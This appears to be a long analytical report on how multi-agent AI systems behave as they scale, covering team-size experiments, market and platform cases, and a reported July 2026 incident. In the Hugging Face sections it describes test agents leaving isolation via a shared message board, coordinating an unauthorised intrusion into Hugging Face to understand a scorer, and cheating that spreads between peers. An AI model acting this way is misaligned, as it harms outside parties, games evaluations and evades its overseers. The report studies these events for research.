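Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation with 20 coefficients to predict the success rate of each configuration. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. It explained 37.3% of the variation in data left out of the fitting. A version with only general ability, number of tools and number of agents explained 36.0%, so the other 16 coefficients added very little.

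Of the 19 coefficients besides the constant, only seven were distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. The coefficients for the number of agents, coordination overhead and error amplification were not among them. The estimate for the number of agents was 0.040, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. The equation therefore gives no evidence that adding agents helps or hurts by itself, or that the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 explain which teams succeed.

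The paper's main conclusion is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In its equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate in standardised units. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. But the 0.040 estimate is very uncertain, so the threshold is uncertain too.

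The coefficient of −0.236 is also weaker evidence than it appears. An ordinary significance test gives it a p-value of 0.004, but the 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and a test that allows for this gives 0.105. Only the coefficient for P alone passes both this test and a correction for testing many coefficients at once. It shows only that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does well, which would be true even if teams made no difference.

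In separate tests on software repair and command-line tasks, the 45% rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But decentralised teams outperformed single agents on office tasks, even though single agents already succeeded on 63% of them, so the rule is at best a rough guide.

The equation correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for a random choice. It did worse with newer models. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on web research, and the equation predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three, but they were not best for any. Even with these newer models, the best teams beat single agents, by 7% for GPT-5.2 and about 40% for the two Gemini models.

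### Teams that write software

Some developers have modelled agent teams on human software companies. MetaGPT, for example, gives agents fixed roles and standard procedures for producing a program. Kim and colleagues cite earlier results on HumanEval, a test of writing short, self-contained functions. In those results, teams kept improving as they grew, and five agents solved 89% of the problems.

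Repairing existing software takes more steps because an agent has to find the fault among many files, change the code and run tests. Kim and colleagues tested this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported by users of public software projects. Single agents fixed 52.2% of the problems, hybrid teams 51.1%, centralised teams 50.6%, decentralised teams 49.4% and independent teams 44.4%.

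Most of these differences are too small to mean much. The study used only 20 problems, so the success rate for one model in one arrangement is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Across all eight models, single agents and hybrid teams differed by about two fixes out of 160 attempts. There is no sign that a team repairs a fault better than one agent, but the results can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

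They also concern several agents working on the same fault. A company with a thousand unrelated faults could give each one to a separate agent. Repairs would then increase in proportion to the number of agents, at least until the agents' changes to the code began to conflict.

### Discussions among copies of one model

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to eight agents, all running the same model. The study assigned the agents different personalities, beliefs and expertise. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, and each read the whole conversation before replying. The first agent then wrote the final answer.

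Teams of small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, did worse than one agent. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the team grew. The best team size depended on the subject. In reasoning subjects such as abstract algebra and formal logic, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was 27 percentage points lower with eight agents than with one. Accuracy in factual subjects depended less on team size.

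The amount of reading in such a discussion grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, because every new message adds to what all later speakers must read. In three rounds, four agents write 12 messages and read earlier messages 66 times in total. Eight agents write 24 messages and read earlier ones 276 times, about four times as many.

Longer conversations might harm accuracy simply because models handle long texts less well. To test this, Li and colleagues added neutral filler so that the text was equally long for every team size. Accuracy still rose and then fell as teams grew. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5 72B scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. Text length therefore can't be the whole explanation for the decline, though the control doesn't show which part of the discussion caused it.

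The researchers used only 17 questions per subject and ran each three times, so those three percentages correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. A gap of four to six answers could easily be chance. Li and colleagues also apply their rise-and-fall rule only to systems in which at least two team sizes match or beat a single agent. This excludes systems that decline from the start, so the later fall is more informative than the rise.

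### The Ringelmann scaling law

In 1913 Maximilien Ringelmann published measurements of people pulling a rope, in which the force per person fell as the group grew. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use his name for a law about agents that all answer the same question. It extends the effective-number formula for correlated errors by letting the correlation change with team size, as cN^(−β). The effective size of a team of N agents is then

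N_eff = N / [1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)].

The constant c sets how strongly the agents' answers agree, and β sets how fast that agreement weakens as the team grows. Three kinds of growth are possible:

- If β is 0, this is the earlier formula with a constant correlation c, and its limit is 1/c. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this limit a hard ceiling.
- If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but ever more slowly. In a large team it is close to N^β/c.
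- If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents.

In the main results, effective size measures the variety of the final answers. It is 1 if all the agents give the same answer and 2 if they split evenly between two answers.

A developer can estimate c and β by running teams of two, three and five agents, measuring the variety of their answers and fitting a curve to the results. As a simplified example with two sizes, suppose the measurements imply a correlation of 0.29 in a team of two and 0.23 in a team of five. Then β is ln(0.29/0.23) divided by ln(5/2), or about 0.25, and c is 0.29 × 2^0.25, or about 0.34. With these values, the formula predicts an effective size of nearly 6 for a team of 30.

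Researchers measured c and β for teams of Qwen2.5 7B agents that answered 1,017 difficult arithmetic word problems in two ways. In debates, the agents read one another's answers and revised their own. In self-correction, each agent revised its answer after seeing only its own earlier one. Debate gave c = 0.57 and a β of 0.014, which is indistinguishable from 0, so the ceiling is 1/0.57, or about 1.8. Self-correction gave c = 0.34 and β = 0.25. The table applies the formula to these values.

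| Agents | Effective size after debate | Effective size after self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 30 (measured) | 1.79 | 6.10 |

Going from five debating agents to thirty therefore added almost no variety. The ceiling was even lower on multiple-choice questions, about 1.2 with or without debate.

Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the ceiling with a mean-field model in which agents tend to adopt the team's most common answer. Suppose an agent reads k others in each of τ rounds, and each reading removes a share α of the remaining disagreement. If D is the disagreement before the debate, about D(1 − α)^(kτ) remains afterwards. The number of agents doesn't appear in this expression, so a larger team with the same k and τ ends up just as uniform. Because only the product kτ matters, reading four agents in each of three rounds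 should have the same effect as reading two in each of six. In teams of ten, these two schedules produced levels of agreement within about 0.03 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Is a larger effective size better?

More varied answers did not make the teams more accurate. On the arithmetic problems, one agent was right about 10% of the time. By majority vote, thirty debating agents reached 26.4% and thirty self-correcting agents reached 28.2%. That difference could be chance, even though the debating team had an effective size of 1.8 and the self-correcting team 6.1. Much of the extra variety was different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured only whether agents were right or wrong on the same questions, self-correcting teams also had a hard ceiling, at an effective size of about 1.4.

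The comparison also suggests that most of the benefit commonly credited to debate came from a second attempt. In debating teams of ten, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one about 18 times as often as the reverse. But once the agents agreed, a vote among them added little. On a set of graduate-level science questions, all thirty debating agents settled on the same wrong answer 48% of the time, which no method of counting votes could correct.

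A low effective size isn't always a fault, because agents that are all correct also give identical answers, and a team can't improve much on a model that is nearly always right. This is partly why more capable models had lower ceilings. With Qwen2.5 32B, the ceiling for debate on the arithmetic problems was 1.3.

Pilots with teams of two, three and five were enough for the law to predict the effective sizes of teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5% to 12%, depending on the model family. The error was 32% to 41% for an ordinary power law and about 70% for a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. This comparison favored the law, because both alternatives had three adjustable constants and only three team sizes to fit them to. The simpler formula with β fixed at 0 had errors of 7% to 14%, so letting β vary improved the predictions only slightly.

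The experiments used mostly small models without tools or assigned roles, and no team had more than 30 agents. Every agent also answered the same question. The law therefore doesn't limit a team whose members do different parts of a job, as in the financial research.

### Is there a power law of output?

Researchers had tried much larger teams long before this law. In 2024 Chen Qian and colleagues introduced MacNet, which linked more than 1,000 agents in a network whose connections all run forwards, without loops. As Li and colleagues describe it, each agent passed information only locally, which limited the amount of text. Performance followed a logistic curve as agents joined, so it also levelled off. MacNet is still evidence that a large team can work if its members don't read everything.

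The studies found several different shapes:

| Quantity | How it changes with team size | Agents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns taken | power law, exponent 1.72 | 1–4 | Kim and colleagues |
| Text read in an open discussion | roughly the square of team size | 1–8 | Li and colleagues |
| Accuracy in an open discussion, larger models | tends to rise, then fall | 1–8 | Li and colleagues |
| Variety of answers after debate | levels off at a ceiling | 2–30 | Bertalanič and Fortuna |
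| Variety after self-correction, arithmetic | approaches a power law, exponent 0.25 | 2–30 | Bertalanič and Fortuna |
| Performance of MacNet | logistic | over 1,000 | Qian and colleagues |

The power laws describe costs and the variety of answers, not the quality of work. Accuracy could follow a power law with a positive exponent only over a limited range, because such a law rises without limit and accuracy can't exceed 100%. A curve that rises and then falls can't be a power law, because its exponent would have to change sign. A fair test for a power law of output would need to measure something without an upper limit, such as the number of useful repairs per day.

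If cost grows as the 1.72 power of team size while accuracy levels off, each additional agent adds more cost and less accuracy than the one before. The best team size then depends on how much a correct answer is worth, and it can be well below the size that gives the highest accuracy.

### Which designs raise the limit?

Dividing the work among agents has the best support, provided the parts are separate. It produced the large gains in financial research, but also the large losses in Minecraft, where the steps had to be done in a fixed order. Limiting which agents read each other's output reduces the amount of text and slows the drift towards agreement. But teams of agents that worked independently did badly on most benchmarks, so cutting all communication isn't a general solution.

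Mixing models raises the ceiling on variety but doesn't remove it. When Bertalanič and Fortuna combined Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, the estimated ceiling for debate on arithmetic rose from about 1.7 to 2.9. They call this an escape from the hard ceiling in their abstract, but β stayed at 0, so the mixed teams still had one. Mixed teams of 30 reached an effective size of only 2.25. Predictions from small pilots were also much less accurate for mixed teams, with an average error of 27%.

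More variety can also mean adding weaker members. On Kim and colleagues' web research tasks, centralised teams that mixed models scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while debating teams that mixed models scored 2 points higher. Centralised teams with one strong and one weak model did better when the strong model did the research than when it was the orchestrator.

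## What have large deployments of interacting machines shown?

Few experiments on teams of AI agents have used more than thirty agents, and researchers chose the tasks. Far more programs already interact in markets and on online platforms, with real consequences. But nobody varied the size of these systems on purpose, so we can learn little from them about the effects of size unless there is a smaller case for comparison.

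### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their investigation of this "flash crash" as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Their account starts with a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, when investors were already nervous.

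The company used a program designed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and then sold them on, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume without bringing in new buyers, so the program sold faster. For example, if the volume rose from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute only because traders were passing the same contracts around, the program's target would double from 4,500 to 9,000.

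In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The futures price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Meanwhile, many automated traders in individual shares had withdrawn, and over 20,000 trades went through at prices more than 60% away from what they had been moments before.

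Over 15,000 accounts traded these futures that day, but the regulators classified only 16 as high-frequency traders. The best comparison is a day within the previous year when the same fund company sold at least as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that day, compared with about 20 minutes for the whole order on 6 May. The size of the order therefore can't explain the crash by itself. The selling method and the state of the market both differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

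The causes are still disputed. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while they were being filled, and that more than half went through while prices were rising. US authorities later blamed the crash partly on Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2017) found that spoofing was an unlikely cause and attributed the crash to market conditions and the way the fund sold.

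In *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) compared the day of the crash with the three days before it and found that high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. Programs that had caused no trouble on ordinary days took part in a crash while trading in the same way. A test on ordinary days would have missed this, however many traders it included, because the large automated seller wasn't trading on those days.

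### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to the stations' profit margins. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred which ones did from sudden shifts in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

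| Local market | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| One station, no local rival | no increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | no change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |
| All stations with local rivals, on average | +9% |

These comparisons are more useful than those for the flash crash because they cover stations that used similar software with no local rival, with a rival that lacked it, and with a rival that also had it. In two-station markets, margins rose only when both stations adopted the software. It could therefore raise margins at two neighbouring stations that both used it, even if it had no such effect at a thousand stations without local rivals.

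A possible explanation is that a station gains few customers by cutting prices if its rival's program quickly matches the cut. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. The data don't prove this, and the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the programs, so they may have misclassified some.

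National adoption can still matter because it affects how often two neighbours both have the software. If 20% of stations adopt it independently, both stations will have it in 4% of two-station markets. If 40% adopt it, both will have it in 16%. Doubling the number of users would then quadruple the number of affected markets, although each effect involves only two stations. Chains often adopt for many stations at once, so the actual figures would differ.

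### Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 27 January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that it has over two million registered agents. In data collected until 29 March, *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found only 175,036 different agents, less than 9% of that number. The platform reported about 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments. Limits on data collection may have hidden some agents, but registrations are clearly a poor measure of how many agents interact.

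It is also unclear how many of the agents act on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes a society without human users. But according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, the site doesn't verify whether an account is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. People also got around the site's checks to run large spam campaigns.

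*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate human involvement. Unsupervised agents tend to post on a regular schedule, so irregular timing suggests that a person stepped in. After an interruption that forced owners to reconnect their agents, 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which is consistent with closely supervised agents returning first. The study also traced six topics that had spread widely, including claims of AI consciousness. Four showed signs of human involvement at their origin, one came from the site's own design and one was unclear. Timing is indirect evidence, but these findings make the topics poor examples of behaviour that arose among the agents.

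The study closest to the question of size is *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026). It compared the numbers of agents and links on Moltbook with those of human networks, and concluded that total interaction rises with size at a similar rate. Unlike well-connected people, however, well-connected agents interacted mostly with poorly connected ones. *The Moltbook Illusion* also found that autonomous agents returned each other's comments 23 times less often than people do.

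Comparing Moltbook with other networks doesn't show how behaviour changed as Moltbook itself grew. The site was smaller in its first days, but its users, human operators and topics changed along with its size. None of these studies placed the same agents on a small and a large version of the site.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some of them used a shared internal service as a message board, and many of those agents later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

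Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most about 6% used the board.

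Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They looked for a general method of getting a passing score anyway, but did not find one during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The check that the agents treated as the biggest obstacle was not part of OpenAI's version of the test.

The agents divided up the work and developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, got no reply and went ahead.

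There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) points out that OpenAI could redact the investigators' report and has not released the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They were more worried about having relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they suspected its summaries might exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

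### The single agent's tendencies

Some of the behaviour began with single agents. OpenAI's technical report describes a training run on 8 May in which an agent couldn't reach online documents it needed and tried on its own to get unauthorised access. This was several days before other agents began exchanging notes. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to end up on the board.

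Impossible tasks had an especially strong effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a later reproduction of the incident, nearly all the agents tried to cheat.

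How often a model tries to compromise infrastructure also depends on the instructions and software it runs with. OpenAI found that the ones it uses for its public products could make such attempts over 100 times rarer on the same kind of task. A test under different conditions could therefore give a very misleading estimate of the rate in deployment, even with the same number of agents.

### What communication added

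Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long time to work. A tendency to cheat doesn't explain these achievements. Some agents ran experiments that could end their own attempt at the task, so that others could learn from the result. This requires at least two agents, since an agent working alone would leave nobody to use the information, but it doesn't require hundreds.

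Communication also brought agents into the attack. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved before one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and participation then rose to over 90%. News of that success seems to have caused this threshold-like rise, rather than the number of agents reaching a critical level. But more agents were also joining the board at about that time, so the two effects are hard to separate completely.

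The news mattered because most of the agents already had the same goal. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping the others. OpenAI also quotes agents that saw the board but refused to take part because the activity was unethical.

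Later experiments give better evidence that communication can change behaviour. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), half of the agents had tasks they couldn't finish. The configuration listed a shared message board for some groups and a read-only copy of a resource for the control groups. Listing the board was enough to make agents start coordinating on it. None of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no agent received a key. The experiment reproduced the first requests for help, but not the successful collaboration that followed in July.

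*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) compared identical models alone and in groups. Agents that saw a teammate's cheat in a shared record often copied it, and cheating spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents. But lone agents with an empty record also cheated when given a single sentence explaining how the system accepted work. Agents therefore influenced each other partly by supplying information that a developer could give to a single agent in a test.

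Even a single peer can affect how agents describe their own cheating. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found that 13.7% of cheating agents called their conduct normal or common practice after a message from a rule-breaking peer, compared with 3.4% when the peer was silent. The result varied greatly between models. Among cheating DeepSeek agents, the figures were 35.6% and 2.1%.

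### What the number of agents added

With tens of thousands of agents running, even a rare action such as starting a message board was likely to happen somewhere. Starting a board may not have been very rare, since agents had used improvised boards since May and had started another about five hours before the main board.

The number of agents also affected which agents could help each other. If 20,000 agents covered all 898 tasks evenly, each task would have about 22 agents. The agent that started the main board later met another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and shared its notes. This could not have happened in a test with one agent per task.

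About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal model. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, and here they may also have looked for help in the same places. Wijk and colleagues suggest that sharing a model helped agents understand very short messages from unfamiliar agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that identifying the board doesn't explain how the agents first converged on it.

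Growth most clearly changed how the agents communicated. Their aims hadn't changed, but the full list of messages had become impractical to read, so some agents set up personal mailboxes. The first, set up on 9 July, received nothing. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and others then copied it. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

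Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The smaller number of agents could explain the fall, but so could the loss of all the attack's main coordinators, or the fact that the attack had produced little of use for fooling the scorer.

### Why the effect of size is hard to isolate

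In most of these cases, something else changed along with size. The flash crash involved an unusual selling program on a day when traders were nervous, and the Hugging Face attack grew as agents made discoveries and new batches joined. The petrol stations are the exception because many local markets had the same small number of stations but different levels of adoption. That made it possible to estimate the effect of interaction, though not of larger groups.

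People also hear mostly about the systems that go wrong. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) counts three independent incident reports in which isolated agents turned a shared location into a message channel or reached outside systems. It also reconstructs another episode, on a public wiki. The July incident is therefore unlikely to be a one-off. But without a count of similar deployments where nothing happened, the reports can't show whether such behaviour becomes more likely per agent as deployments grow.

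A direct test would give agents the same model, tasks, budgets and message board, and vary only their number, as the naming-game experiments did. The replications of the July incident have instead changed the channel or the instructions. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, for example, agents contacted one another much more often after the researchers added one sentence to their instructions saying they had been trained to collaborate. A developer comparing a small test with a large deployment would have to keep even details like this the same before attributing a difference to size.

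## Do the laws for organisms and cities carry over to AI deployments?

Few experiments vary only the number of AI agents, so a general law of size would be valuable. If AI deployments scaled as animals or cities do, a developer could measure a small one and calculate how a large one would behave. But the explanations of those laws depend on features such as a supply network, or a number of contacts per person that rises with population. There is no particular reason to expect a deployment without these features to follow the law.

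### The supply network

West's derivation of the 3/4 exponent assumes a branching network that reaches every part of a three-dimensional body. Distance matters because a larger body needs longer vessels, and the blood in them adds to the animal's mass. In *What Can Blue Whales Shrews and Megacities Tell Us About Energy Systems*, a podcast from the investment bank William Blair, West used the same network to explain why mammals can't grow beyond a certain size. As a body grows, its capillaries get further apart, until they can't feed the cells between them. If the number of capillaries grows as body mass to the power of 3/4, each capillary in an animal 10,000 times as heavy has to supply ten times as much tissue.

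AI agents have no such geometry. Their messages travel through cables, but adding an agent doesn't put the others further apart, and the cables don't count towards an agent's size. A data centre has power lines and cooling pipes that fill a building, so a law like West's might describe its electricity use, but it wouldn't predict what the agents running there will agree on or get wrong.

Blood vessels also have a fixed hierarchy, with every capillary downstream of one aorta. A large population of agents doesn't necessarily develop a similar hierarchy. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* finds no lasting central agents on the social network Moltbook, and argues that the site had more than enough members and activity for some to appear.

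### Identical end units

West's model assumes that units such as capillaries work in the same way in systems of every size, from a mouse to a whale. Copies of an AI model seem even more alike than capillaries, since they share every parameter. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt, so agents may not work in the same way in deployments of different sizes.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained small "organisations" in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. The agents all run the same model and differ only in the text they have received, yet they do different jobs. In De Marzo's experiment, the agents' prompts grew longer as the group grew, and most models eventually became less likely to follow the majority. So agents with identical parameters can still change their behaviour as the system grows.

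Because the copies are identical, a developer can change all of them at once with an update, which nobody can do to the residents of a city. An update can create a false exponent. Suppose the cost of a query doesn't depend on the number of queries. If the number of queries quadruples over a year and an update halves the cost of each, total cost only doubles, which gives an exponent of 0.5. An analyst might mistake this for an economy of scale, even though the saving came entirely from the update.

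### Selection for efficiency

The derivation also assumes that evolution has minimised the energy lost in pumping blood. Companies have reasons to cut the cost of running AI systems, but that doesn't mean their designs are close to the cheapest possible.

Training is a closer counterpart to evolution. Zarov and colleagues gave all the agents in an organisation the same reward, based on what they jointly achieved before a deadline. They compare the agents' shared parameters to a gene pool, because training reinforces the specialist roles that succeed. During training, the share of hires with a leading role rose from about 1% to 11% in software-building tasks. The share of attempts in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%. The researchers interpret the new hierarchies as a way to manage communication overhead.

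However, training rewarded good results within the time limit, not minimal communication. The computation used for communication per hour rose during training, along with performance, though part of the rise may come from keeping more agents busy. Selection of this kind can improve an organisation, but it doesn't meet the requirement in West's derivation that transport use as few resources as possible.

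### Contacts per agent

The usual explanation for cities needs contacts per person to rise slowly with population, which Bettencourt attributes to crowding on shared streets.

AI agents don't share streets, so the designer of a system decides how their contacts grow with its size, from none at any size to contact with every other agent. A designer could choose a rule in between that matched the exponent for cities, but nothing about AI agents makes that rule more likely than another. The city model also assumes that each contact produces the same output in a small city as in a large one. That may not hold for AI teams, where measured coordination overhead rose faster than team size and debate made agents' answers more alike.

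On an open platform, the agents or their owners decide whom to contact. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* found that Moltbook's number of links is typical of human networks. But data from one platform at one size can't show whether contacts per agent rise as a platform grows.

Other data suggest that many Moltbook members had little contact with each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* reports that 38,830 agents had written posts and 18,285 had written comments by 8 February 2026, so more than half of the agents that posted had never commented. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that most discussions were either minimal or had many direct replies but little further conversation. A platform like this can gain many members and posts without a similar increase in contact between agents.

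### Is there a scaling law across deployments?

AI deployments might still follow a power law for some other reason. To find out, researchers would need to compare many similar deployments of different sizes, and no one seems to have published such a comparison.

The nearest attempt is by Zarov and colleagues, who compared their organisations of AI agents with cities. They found that output scales differently depending on how open-ended the task is, and they report exponents of 0.41 and 1.13. Eight agents would produce 2.3 times as much as one if output grew with an exponent of 0.41, and 10.5 times as much with an exponent of 1.13. The higher exponent is almost the same as the one for wages in US cities. But the organisations had at most nine agents, and the researchers caution that the range of sizes is small.

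*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that upvotes on Moltbook discussions scale with discussion size with an exponent of about 0.79, so a discussion twice as large would get about 73% more upvotes. The paper compares discussions on one platform, so this result doesn't show what happens when the platform gains agents.

Evidence from real language models is even scarcer for very large populations. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the number of agents rather than the size of the model, but its tests with language models stop at 1,000 agents. Its results for more than a million agents come from formulas and a small trained network applied to social media data from Bluesky.

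Researchers would also have to decide what to count as size. An animal's size can be measured by its mass, but a deployment's could be measured by its number of queries, users, copies or agents. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) distinguishes between adding agents or roles, giving agents more memory, and improving their models or tools. A company may do all of these as its service grows, so researchers who compare only the number of agents could credit the extra agents with gains that came from better tools.

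Even a good cross-sectional law might not predict how one deployment changes as it grows. Marquis and Barthelemy argue that such a law predicts the growth of a single system only if large systems are roughly scaled-up versions of small ones and their histories matter little. They accept that Kleiber's law meets these conditions, because animals of different sizes face comparable constraints on transport. Deployments differ in their models, users, safeguards and past updates, so in this respect they look more like cities than animals.

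Suppose services with more users make fewer errors per query. This might be because unreliable services never attract many users. In that case, growth would not make a small service more reliable, even though larger services do make fewer errors.

AI developers can restart the same system with a different number of agents, an experiment that urban researchers cannot run on a city.

### What complexity scientists have said about AI

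West has spoken publicly about AI mostly as one of the innovations that are changing society. On Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll described a talk in which "Geoffrey", evidently West, urged listeners to take the idea of a technological singularity seriously. The talk's evidence included how quickly people adopt new technologies, with ChatGPT the fastest of its kind. In *The Scaling Laws That Govern Everything, Including Companies*, an interview with the business writer Hinssen (2026), West worried that a small elite might come to control everything while the rest of society loses agency.

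Neither statement is about how a deployment's behaviour changes with its size. Fast adoption leaves less time to find problems before a service has many users, but it doesn't imply that the service behaves differently at that scale.

The interview contains a claim about large numbers of agents, but it is Hinssen's own. He writes, without giving data, that a company of 30 people with 270 AI agents can outperform a corporation with ten times its headcount. If the agents are counted, both have 300 members, so equal output would mean that an agent does about as much as an employee, with no extra benefit from size.

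Other people have applied West's ideas to AI. Haskell, in *When Scaling Stops*, writes that he could have predicted the disappointing returns from ever larger language models, but this concerns the scale of models, not the scale of deployments. You On AI's *Geoffrey West — On AI* is an imitation written by a language model, and its opening note explains that West neither wrote nor endorsed it.

West's colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity research, have mostly discussed different questions:

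- Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, examine whether language models have emergent abilities. They describe emergence as the appearance of higher-level properties that a few variables can describe in place of a great many detailed mechanisms.
- The episode description of The Generalist's *Maintaining Human Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025) summarises a warning by David Krakauer, the institute's president. He thinks the more immediate threat from language models is that addictive, low-quality information will weaken people's ability to think.
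- Christopher Kempes and Krakauer, in Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), argue that scientists will still have work if machines solve practical problems faster, because science also seeks understanding. They note that more people than ever play chess, although computers have long outclassed them.
- Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group that tried a different biological analogy, in which separate organisms combine into a new form of life.

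The definition by Krakauer and colleagues is the most useful of these for deployments, although they apply it to single models. By their standard, a group of agents is emergent in a useful sense if researchers can find a short description that still predicts what the group will do. In the Curie-Weiss model, one number, the average opinion, can replace the separate opinions of 1,000 agents. The naming game is harder to simplify, since its theory uses the share of agents with each of 1,365 possible memories.

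The World Economic Forum's *Forget about 'killer robots'*, a 2017 essay by a complexity researcher who studied the bots that edit Wikipedia, makes a more direct claim about numbers. It says that a system's unpredictability "increases exponentially" as more individuals join it. The essay doesn't measure this, and its main example, bots that undid each other's edits for years without anyone noticing, requires only two bots. It also reports that bots worked together much better on the German Wikipedia than on the Portuguese one, and attributes this to the people who ran them. Contrary to the essay's claim about numbers, larger groups of agents in the naming game were more predictable than small ones.

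### What remains of the analogy

The best defence of the analogy is West's own account of what his theory is for. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2018), he recalls a biologist who asked what the theory could tell him about crayfish. West replied that the theory is idealised and provides a baseline for studying how a particular system deviates. In Farnam Street's *Geoffrey West*, he adds that people almost always assume scaling is linear, meaning that doubling the size doubles everything.

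Developers can make this mistake with agents. If ten agents each send one message to every other agent, they send 90 messages. Someone who multiplied by 100 would expect 1,000 agents to send 9,000, but they would send 999,000. To avoid this, a developer could measure cost, messages, errors and human interventions per agent at several deployment sizes, and look for any that don't stay constant. These measurements would be worthwhile even if none of the quantities followed a power law.

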